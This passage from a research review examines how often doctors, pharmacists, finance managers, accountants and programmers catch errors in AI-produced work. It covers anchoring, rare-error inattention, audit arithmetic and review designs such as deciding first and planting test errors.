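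Researchers set the AI's error rate in experiments like these, and a rate of 30 percent may be much higher than a working system's. In real screening, radiologists have done better with AI than without it. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced their reading workload by 44 percent. An interim analysis found a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent in both groups.

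MASAI tested image-reading software, not a language model, and it counted cancers rather than the AI's mistakes. It shows that doctors and an AI system can do well together even if the doctors miss some of the system's errors. Sánchez considers the evidence of benefit in such detection tasks stronger than the evidence, from smaller or non-randomised studies, of harm from automation bias.

### Good advice that doctors leave out

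Doctors who review a model's advice can also reject too much of it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026), the study that Doximity cites in support of its own product, included a randomised experiment with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each physician received six cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. For two cases, they could use only conventional resources such as internet searches and reference works. For two others, they could also use a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and for the last two they could use anything they liked.

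The physicians wrote 606 management plans, which a language model scored against specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions. Plans scored higher when the physicians had access to AI. But the physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Their plans with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions added would have scored higher than either the original plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone.

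This experiment measured whether a plan contained the right actions, and most of the severe errors by the models in the wider study were omissions. It doesn't provide a detection rate, because the researchers didn't plant any errors. It is also a weak test of whether physicians catch wrong numbers. A plan that named the right drug with a different dose or duration could still get half credit for that action, so a dangerous dose might lower a physician's score very little.

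An earlier randomised trial found an even larger gap between how well a model performed and how much it helped doctors. Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to it scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In ordinary practice, too, doctors don't necessarily copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot called PreA prepared information for consultations with real patients. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from a doctor's notes whether the doctor had received PreA's assessment, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but much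 weaker evidence about single errors, because one wrong creatinine value copied into a few notes would be very unlikely to show up in such a comparison.

Doctors who ignore most of a model's advice avoid more of its mistakes, but they also lose its help. Lopez and colleagues found a similar problem in the models they tested. Models that were less influenced by doctors' wrong opinions also tended to be less influenced by correct ones.

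### Pharmacists and prescribing errors

Clinicians can also use a model to find errors that people have made. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this with six hospital pharmacists and 40 written cases containing 91 prescribing errors. An expert panel judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm. The pharmacists reviewed cases with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

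Working alone, the pharmacists found 46 percent of the errors. With the model, they found 61 percent of all errors and 66 percent of those that could cause serious harm. The model alone found 52 percent of the serious errors, so the pharmacists and the model did better together than either did alone. The share of flagged problems that were real was also higher when the pharmacists used the model, at about 57 percent compared with 52 percent without it.

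The gain is large enough to matter in a hospital, but it is not well established. Accuracy did not differ significantly overall between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together (p = 0.38), meaning that differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The study had only six pharmacists, whose results varied a lot, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

Most of the errors in the cases were non-numerical, such as dangerous combinations of drugs, side effects that called for a change of treatment, and drugs that were unsuitable for the patient. The category closest to numerical errors was inappropriate dosage regimens, meaning a dose, frequency or duration that needed adjusting. It was also the only category in which the pharmacists did worse with the model, finding 52 percent of these errors alone and 43 percent with its help.

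Ong and colleagues note that dosing practices vary between regions and hospitals, and that the model had learned from general text rather than current dosing guidelines. They compare the result to a study in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. A model that overlooks or approves a wrong dose could lead a pharmacist to stop checking it. But if the overall 15-point improvement could be due to chance, the 9-point drop in one category could be too.

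Even without a model to mislead them, the pharmacists missed almost half of the dosage errors. They were reviewing written cases in a study about finding prescribing errors.

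## Do financial reviewers catch the errors that reach them?

In the closest available experiment, managers in finance and human resources found about 41 percent of the errors planted in drafts they believed an AI tool had written. The low rate may have little to do with AI, because people also miss many errors in other people's spreadsheets.

### Checking spreadsheets without AI

In 1999, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii ran an experiment in which students looked for planted errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors, and groups found 83 percent.

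If the three members' misses had been independent, the groups would have missed about 5 percent (0.37³) of the errors. They missed 17 percent, probably because some errors were hard for everyone to find.

Panko also warned that omissions are especially hard to detect, because there is no wrong cell to notice. Language models have similar trouble. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave 20 models a simple spreadsheet about a computer chip factory with 12 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, but Copilot found only four. Several models overlooked profit formulas that left out fixed costs, and many missed numbers that were obviously out of line.

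### Managers reviewing AI drafts

Almost all the direct evidence on financial reviewers comes from *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026). Finance managers received five budget documents and human resources managers received five job descriptions, all with planted errors. They had 20 minutes to flag problems in as many documents as they could. The researchers told one group that the drafts came from an AI tool, another that they came from an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee named Alex.

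The 41 percent detection rate comes from the AI tool group. About 70 percent of the problems these managers flagged were real errors. Both figures were nearly the same in the other two groups, so special trust in AI probably doesn't explain most of the missed errors. Time pressure is a more likely explanation, since the managers had only 20 minutes, or four minutes per document.

The results combine both professions, so 41 percent isn't a rate for finance alone. The State of Brand, a business website, gives an example error from each field. One budget document stated that a contract would reduce costs, but the attached spreadsheet showed expenses rising. A job description for an entry-level post called for more than ten years of experience. A reader could find either contradiction without opening another file, so managers would probably catch fewer silent errors, such as last year's rent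 in a budget.

The managers were also poor judges of their own reviews. When they could request a second review without penalty, 97 percent of the AI tool group did. The researchers then offered the choice again, but this time managers who requested a second review would gain prize tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lose tickets if they had found more. Under these terms, 46 percent requested one. Only 58 percent of the group made the choice that matched their performance, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

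BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors when the researchers described the AI as an employee. The preliminary paper shows a drop of about that size only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Their detection rate fell from 37 to about 30 percent. These managers made up 23 percent of the original survey, which probably left fewer than 60 in each group, so the result needs repeating. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* likewise reports no significant difference across the whole sample.

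Reviewers can also reject good advice. Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which auditors assessed a client's discount rate for valuing an asset. A valuation specialist always warned that the rate was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skills tended to give the warning less weight when the specialist had relied more on AI. The experiment measured how auditors used correct advice, so it doesn't show how often they catch wrong numbers.

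### Accountants who use AI at work

Accountants' daily work provides indirect evidence. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms (described in Murray, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*).

Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week and finished monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. They moved about 8.5 percent of their time from routine data entry to tasks such as advising clients and checking quality. Their ledgers were 12 percent more detailed. For example, they listed bonuses and benefits separately instead of putting both under payroll.

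None of these figures is an error rate. A payment can still be in the wrong category in a detailed ledger, and accountants who chose to use AI may already have been faster. The survey has a similar weakness, since nearly all the respondents used software from the company that worked with the researchers (*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*, 2025).

Experienced accountants stepped in more often when the software gave its suggestions low confidence scores, while junior staff were more likely to accept a suggestion even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, add that less experienced accountants may also underuse the AI's suggestions.

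Checking low-confidence entries first is a sensible use of time, but it can't catch an error the software makes with high confidence. Suppose a company pays $12,000 in December for next year's insurance, and the software records the whole amount as a December expense with 97 percent confidence. The whole amount is next year's expense. Even an experienced accountant will miss this error if they open only the low-confidence entries.

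A controlled experiment could measure how often that happens. Choi and Xie registered one, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), in which about 300 accountants would do tasks such as categorising transactions and reconciling accounts. They describe the results so far as a preliminary analysis of a pilot. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments with auditors.

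### Published errors

In one confirmed case, human editors at CNET, a technology news site, missed a wrong number in an AI-written article about personal finance. CNET published dozens of these articles in late 2022 and early 2023, and its staff edited them before publication. One stated that a $10,000 savings deposit at 3 percent interest, compounded annually, would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would actually earn $300.

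After a year, the balance is $10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300, of which $300 is interest. The multiplication was right, but the article presented the balance as the amount earned, so this was a definition error. Changing "earn" to "have" would have corrected the sentence. An editor could have found the mistake without a source document by working out 3 percent of $10,000. CNET corrected the article after another news site, Futurism, pointed out the error in January 2023.

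Large accounting firms have also released AI errors to clients. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, according to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*. AB magazine reports that EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 because AI had invented up to 60 percent of its references. These were false citations that anyone could have tried to look up, so somebody skipped a basic check. The cases don't show how often wrong numbers get through.

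AI errors may fairly often reach a board or an outside audience. In a survey covered by Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26 percent of respondents said this had happened. The survey didn't separate numerical errors from other kinds.

### The BCG consultants

*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on AI use by more than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Some of them had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Details in the interviews pointed to a different answer from the one the spreadsheet suggested.

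Consultants who used GPT-4 reached the right recommendation 19 percentage points less often than those who worked without it. Martinez and Mezitis (2023) reported that AI made consultants more productive and accurate on other tasks, which suited the model better.

The experiment measured wrong recommendations rather than wrong numbers, and it used GPT-4, which is long obsolete. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) is a newer version of the paper, but nobody seems to have repeated the business case with a current model. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, a later experiment that also involved BCG researchers, instead tested whether AI helps people do work they lack the skills for.

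### Human checkpoints in AI-assisted research

Reviewers may do better if they must approve the work at fixed points instead of reading it once at the end. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, but in social science research, not in financial practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out whole studies using four datasets, including British health data and population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

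In 100 runs, the model wrote its own code and completed every stage without human approval. In another 100, fixed code processed the data and calculated the statistics, and a human researcher had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the finished paper. Three experts, who didn't know which system had produced each study, found critical failures in 72 percent of the first set and 16 percent of the second.

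Part of that improvement comes from how Zhu and colleagues defined failure. They counted a run as a success if the researcher refused to approve a flawed study, because the flaw went no further. The share of runs without a credible method for establishing causation fell by less, from 69 to 35 percent. A safety check should refuse a bad study, but the person who wanted the study is then left with nothing to use. A lender that rejected a third of its credit memos would have the same problem.

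A smaller experiment with 80 runs separated the effect of the checkpoints from that of the fixed code. The table shows the share of runs with a critical failure.

| | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

The fixed code seems to have helped more than the people did. Seven of 20 runs failed with the fixed code alone, and four of 20 failed when checkpoints were added, a difference that could easily be chance.

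Most of the failures in the main experiment were not numerical. The category closest to a numerical error was a mismatch between the results and the text, such as a misreported coefficient. It was the main problem in 18 runs without checkpoints and three with them. Of the other 13 failures in runs with checkpoints, five involved weak methods, four involved questions that the data couldn't answer, three involved invented references or facts, and one was a data error.

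One of the rejected studies compared rural and urban patients to measure how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation. A statistical test showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate its effect. The AI reviewers understated this problem at first, but repeated reviews made it more prominent, and the researcher refused to approve the paper. The failed test was a visible warning, which a silent numerical error would not give.

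Even a person who recalculates a number can miss the error. *PaperAnchor* (2026) examined 300 numbers from research papers that AI agents had drafted. Two language models, working separately, agreed that 13 were wrong. A human checker who recomputed those 13 from the raw files accepted six. For three of the six, the checker had relied on notes in a results file, which a second human checker rejected as evidence. One checker and 13 numbers are too few to establish a detection rate, and the two models could have made some of the same mistakes. But a financial analyst could go wrong in the same way by checking a figure against a management summary instead of the accounts.

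People may not realise that they have checked the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work contained silent defects, though not specifically numerical ones. They ran tests and inspected the output, but these checks often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their detection rates varied widely.

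### When checking costs as much as rebuilding

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how error detection depends on the number of figures a reviewer looks up in the source. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results may not hold for people. Each faulty draft contained one wrong figure, such as an outdated value, another company's figure or a number with two digits swapped. With no lookups, the model found none of the errors in 25 drafts. It found 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine. A single random lookup would have found about 15 percent, so the model was better than chance at choosing which figures to check.

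A financial workbook can contain thousands of cells. Krumdick and colleagues report that experts needed more than 2.5 hours on average to grade a FrontierFinance task, compared with 18.3 hours to build the workbook. Whether a model saves time also depends on how often its workbook is so poor that the analyst has to start again. If *B* is the time to build a workbook by hand, *C* the time to check the model's version, *R* the time to repair a usable one, and *p* the share that need rebuilding, the average time with the model is:

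C + pB + (1 − p)R

The model saves time only if this total is less than *B*. Even if the usable workbooks need no repairs, checking has to take less than (1 − p)*B*. Two of GPT-5.4's ten workbooks needed rebuilding, so its limit is 0.8 × 18.3, or 14.6 hours. Six of Claude Opus 4.6's ten needed rebuilding, so its limit is 7.3 hours. These limits are rough because each is based on ten workbooks, and newer models probably produce fewer workbooks that need rebuilding.

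Grading was well within both limits, but the graders scored each workbook against a guide and did not certify every cell. Tracing each input to a company filing and following each formula could take far longer, especially if the layout is strange. For example, one agent built about 88 hidden rows with white text to imitate a feature Excel already has.

An analyst can save time by looking for fatal faults first. Krumdick and colleagues' graders began by checking whether a workbook used the wrong financial year or contained typed-in values instead of formulas. But these checks won't catch every bad workbook. On the harder tasks in *MBABench-2.0*, the agents' workbooks stayed complete and well structured even when the financial model inside was wrong.

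More accurate models reduce the need to rebuild, but each remaining error takes longer to find. The investment memos that Luo and colleagues tested contained roughly 55 claims each, of which 0.7 on average were contradicted. If an analyst spent two minutes on each claim, checking a memo would take almost two hours, or about two and a half hours for every error found. With a model that made a tenth as many errors, finding one would take about 25 hours. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that as AI becomes more reliable, employers may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check it properly.

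## Why do reviewers miss plausible wrong numbers, and what helps?

People catch many wrong numbers if the right one is on the same screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and participants had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves and based the wrong ones on mistakes language models had made in the same task. Most of these were extraction errors.

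| Error in the figure | Caught |
|---|---|
| A slip, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Value for the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
| Value that broke the task's rules on what to count | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but people still missed most violations. Each rate is based on very few tables, and four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Reviewers in a hospital or bank would probably catch fewer such errors, because they check more figures and often have to open another file to find the source.

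*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between having the right information and noticing it. Everyone in the emissions experiment had the right information, so those who missed errors either didn't notice it or didn't understand it. A pharmacist who sees only a clearance of 42.5 doesn't have the information needed to spot an error.

### Anchoring on the displayed figure

People anchor on numbers they have just seen, as models do. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had 732 online workers estimate the chance that borrowers would default on a loan. In a parallel test, 1,156 people estimated the chance that defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date. Some worked alone, and others saw a risk score from a statistical model. The researchers measured the score's influence as a weight:

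weight = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) ÷ (score − estimate without it)

The strength of an anchor can depend on the race of the person being assessed. A weight of 0.5 means people moved halfway from their own estimate toward the score, such as from 20 percent to 30 percent after seeing a score of 40 percent. When the score was higher than people's usual estimate, its average weight was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones.

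Following the score made sense on average because it predicted better than people did alone. But participants couldn't tell when it was wrong. In nine of the ten conditions with a score, they gave it no more weight when it was accurate than when it was inaccurate. Explanations of the score didn't improve their predictions. The study tested laypeople and planted no errors, so it doesn't measure how often loan officers catch errors.

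Experts also anchor on figures they are shown. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made numerical assessments with an AI's figure in view. By a slightly different measure, they gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.57 and the AI's figure a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a number also swayed people's estimates more when they saw it before background information than after. If the true answer were 100 and the number 200, the results would correspond to an average estimate of 149 when the number came first and 132 when it came second. Showing a doctor the laboratory results before the model's clearance should therefore cause less anchoring than showing the clearance first.

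### Rare errors

People who watch for a signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, according to research that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that attention can fade quickly. It tested errors in program code, some of which produced wrong numbers. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative.

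Beck and colleagues found no such effect with numbers. Participants whose first three figures were all correct caught later errors about as often as those whose first three were all wrong. Three correct figures may be too few to make anyone complacent, and errors were common in the rest of the task. Neither experiment tested what happens when an analyst reads 500 correct figures before the first wrong one.

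### Checking the wrong thing

Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They did more than the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, so most misses weren't due to a lack of effort.

One task was to write a billing program that kept a running total of a customer's charges. The faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal the error, because the program would return $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

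Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. In 79 percent of the cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Reviewers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the defect. In the emissions experiment, right and wrong judgements both took about 55 seconds. Extra time helps only if a reviewer spends it on a check that could reveal the error.

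Checking a figure against its source also takes effort, and people seem to avoid even small amounts of it. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer wrong figures than the group that only had to click "incorrect", even though the correct value was usually in the table in front of them.

### Real staff and wrong risk scores

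People can do better in real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A statistical model, not a language model, gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a fault made some database queries return zero, so staff saw silent numerical errors, scores that were wrong but looked normal.

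Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Although a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate a case in this top group, staff investigated only 57 percent of the cases that the fault had wrongly put there, compared with 66 percent of the whole group.

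The staff had heard the calls and could open the original records, which gave them reasons to doubt particular scores, though they apparently didn't discover the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that staff had this access and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They ask whether people hired later would do as well.

Loss of skill is the cause with the least evidence here. A programmer interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* reported becoming rusty after leaving all coding to AI, but an interview can't measure a decline. In the experiment, beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. If skill in the task helps people find errors, losing it should make them worse reviewers. *Large language models require a new form of oversight*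 (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends that health professionals regularly practise high-impact tasks without AI, but offers no trial of whether this works.

### How many errors are left after review

If a file has 100 figures and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

If each of the 100 figures in a file has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and a reviewer finds 60 percent of the errors and introduces none, the chance that any given figure is still wrong is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 percent. The chance that the file still contains at least one error is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 33 percent.

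Now suppose a better model halves the error rate, and the reviewer becomes less attentive because there is less to find.

| Figures wrong in the draft | Errors found in review | Files with an error left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 36% |

If the detection rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, it cancels out the improvement in the model. But a large enough improvement outweighs any fall in detection, because a model that gets fewer than 0.4 percent of its figures wrong leaves fewer errors than the original arrangement even without review. At 0.1 percent, about 10 percent of unreviewed files would still contain an error.

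Real errors cluster, as they did in GPT-5.5's investment memos, so fewer files would contain errors than the table suggests, but each of those files would contain more. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, whether they halve a dose of paracetamol or double a dose of enoxaparin.

### When people and models fail on the same cases

A second reviewer who also finds 60 percent of errors would cut the share of files with an error from 33 to 15 percent if the reviewers' misses were independent. If the misses had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be 24 percent, by the joint-failure formula used earlier for automatic checks. If both reviewers compare the figures with the same outdated summary, they will both miss every error in it.

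The same applies to a clinician who checks a model. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a model. A clinician would record an answer to each case without seeing the model's. The model would answer from the same information, and evaluators would compare both answers with a reference standard. The proposal concerns diagnoses and treatment plans, but a hospital could use it for calculated scores too.

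Nobody has carried out the audit yet. Amoei and colleagues illustrate it with invented results for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5 percent, which is 2.1 times as many. The clinician is also wrong in 15 of the 75 cases that the model gets wrong, or 20 percent. This is about twice the clinician's overall error rate, in the cases where the model most needs checking.

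A hospital would need a very large audit to rule out such overlap. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as independence predicts, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the margin of error includes that limit. At the error rates in the table, if a clinician's and a model's errors were independent, the model would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts determine the correct answers for 20,000 cases. Those answers would also need careful checking, as the history of MedCalc-Bench shows.

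The limited evidence on whether people and AI make the same errors is mixed. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than different models' errors did from each other. They also cite mammography research in which lesions that were hard for radiologists were also hard for AI. Both findings concern diagnosis. For silent numerical errors, the overlap between a person's errors and a model's probably depends mainly on whether they use the same inputs.

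### Deciding before seeing the answer

Reviewers who reach their own answer first can't anchor on the model's. Green and Chen tested this by having some participants make a prediction before seeing the risk score and then revise it. This group made the most accurate predictions. In the loan test, they closed 82 percent of the accuracy gap between people working alone and the score, compared with 68 percent for those who saw the score immediately. In the defendant test, the figures were 60 and 46 percent. The racial gap in how much weight participants gave the score also shrank, from 0.38 to 0.07.

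Part of the benefit came from practice, since even the predictions this group made before seeing each score were better than those of people who never saw a score. Deciding first didn't help them recognise a bad score. In both tests, they tended to rate the score as more accurate when it was less accurate.

A disagreement is easier to interpret when the task is a calculation. A pharmacist who calculates a creatinine clearance of 28.3 from this morning's blood test and then sees 42.5 knows that one of the two is wrong and can look for the reason. That calculation takes a minute or two. Independently rebuilding a financial workbook that takes 18 hours would make little sense, although an analyst could work out a few key totals before looking at the finished workbook.

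The model should not see the person's answer either. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3 percent when it answered first.

### Prompts that force a check

Evidence is mixed on cognitive forcing, the use of prompts that make people stop and think. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which teaching medical students to use such prompts failed to reduce diagnostic errors. *Looks Fine to Me* cites an earlier study that found such prompts can reduce overreliance on AI. Neither study tested the prompts on wrong numbers.

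In the emissions experiment, the requirement to enter a correct value was a kind of forced check, but it had the unwanted effect of creating extra work only for people who found an error. However, it also made participants reject fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer (68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without).

A better design would require the same work whatever the reviewer decides. For example, a hospital could ask everyone who approves a clearance to enter the date of the blood test. The pharmacist would then have to open the laboratory results, which ticking a box labelled "I have checked this" would not require. The experiments didn't test this design, but it is a reasonable inference from them.

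### Sending reviewers to the right figures

Reviewers can't trace every figure in a large file, so many systems send them only the uncertain or important ones, as the Stanford audit did with its disputed cases. The success of this approach depends on how well the system ranks its own answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work but 29.6 percent of the second's, probably because the second system's warnings pointed to its errors more often.

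Reviewers also need to look at some unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The number of jurisdictions that reached the study's target depended on what share of the detectable errors the AI flagged:

| Detectable errors that the AI flags | People review only flagged cases | People also do ordinary reviews |
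|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

The simulation was built so that the AI couldn't detect certain types of error, so even perfect flagging would miss them. It also assumed fixed success rates for human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would neglect the unflagged cases.

Choosing figures for review by their importance raises a similar problem. If a hospital sent a pharmacist only the clearances between 28 and 32, which are close to the limit for enoxaparin, nobody would check the wrong figure of 42.5. Reviewing every order for a dangerous drug in a patient with weak kidneys would take longer but would include this case.

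### Double checks, planted errors and training

In an *independent double check*, a second person starts again from the source without seeing the first answer. This should catch more silent errors than a second signature, for the same reason that deciding first does. Amoei and colleagues recommend it for cases where the clinician and the model disagree. Limiting it to those cases saves time but leaves out cases where both made the same mistake.

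An employer can also plant known errors in reviewers' work to measure how many they find. Most of the detection rates for clinicians and managers in the last two chapters of evidence came from such experiments. Small tests give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82 percent of digit slips but only 31 percent of rule violations, so a test made only of digit slips would not have revealed the lower rate.

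Planting errors could also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but reviewers may then catch a larger share of errors during the test than they would on an ordinary day. Somebody must also remove every planted error before the file reaches a patient or client.

Training has helped in some cases and failed in others. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first three tasks, then saw their results and fixed 51 percent in the later ones. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Some had also guessed by then that the tasks contained traps, which an employee at work would have less reason to suspect.

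In Green and Chen's experiment, feedback made people's predictions worse. Participants who learned after each prediction whether the borrower had defaulted began to predict a 0 or 100 percent chance of default more often, as though they should have known the outcome. Reviewers would probably benefit more from seeing which figure was wrong and where the right one was than from learning how the case turned out. General lessons about AI don't seem to be enough, since the doctors in Pakistan who had received AI training were still vulnerable to wrong advice.

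In the emissions experiment, people who viewed AI less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus made no difference, although it was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth of participants.

### Why counting edits doesn't measure safety

Hospitals and banks can easily count how often people change a model's draft, but that count includes style changes and new mistakes as well as corrections.

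| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Figures edited | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong figures corrected | 6 | 5 |
| Right figures made wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Errors left | 6 | 5 |

Team A edits ten times as many figures and finds more errors, but its final file is slightly worse. Working this out requires three versions of each figure: the model's draft, the final record and the value in the source. Comparing the draft with the source gives the model's error rate. Comparing both with the final record shows which errors reviewers corrected, missed or introduced.

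*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. The figure covers harmful recommendations in general, not wrong numbers specifically. Someone had to determine which recommendations were harmful to produce it, because a count of edits alone would not show that.

The comparison is practical only on a sample, since tracing every figure would amount to reviewing the file again. The sample has to be fairly large. If an auditor traces 750 randomly chosen figures to their sources and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent. At that rate, about a third of files with 100 figures would contain at least one error.

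### Corrections that cause new errors

Reviewers sometimes change a right number to a wrong one. In the emissions experiment, the supposedly AI-extracted figure for the technology company BlackBerry was correct, but participants had to know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions to be sure of that. Only 21 percent judged it correctly.

Even a low rate of false corrections matters when most figures are right. In the file with 100 figures, suppose the reviewer still finds 60 percent of the errors but also changes one correct figure in 500 to a wrong one. The chance of at least one error in the final file rises from 33 to 45 percent.

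A correct correction can also lead to trouble later. Chen and colleagues had AI systems manage hospital cases step by step and intervened after the first serious mistake. These were errors of diagnosis and treatment, not of number. In 150 such cases, physicians judged what happened next:

| Feedback to the AI system | First error resolved | New potentially unsafe decision soon after |
|---|---|---|
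| "Not accepted, reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| The problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection usually failed because it gave the system no information about what was wrong. The detailed correction worked much better, but the system recovered without a new problem within the next two steps in only 39.6 percent of cases.

The corrections were seldom wrong, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems sometimes kept applying them after the patient's condition had changed. This could also happen with the 80-year-old woman. The pharmacist tells the system to use a creatinine of 1.5, which gives a clearance of 28.3 and the lower dose of enoxaparin. Three days later, her creatinine has fallen to 1.1 and her clearance has risen to 38.6. If the system still uses 1.5, she gets half the dose she needs. The pharmacist could have avoided this by telling the system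 to use the latest blood test.

### Monitoring by capability

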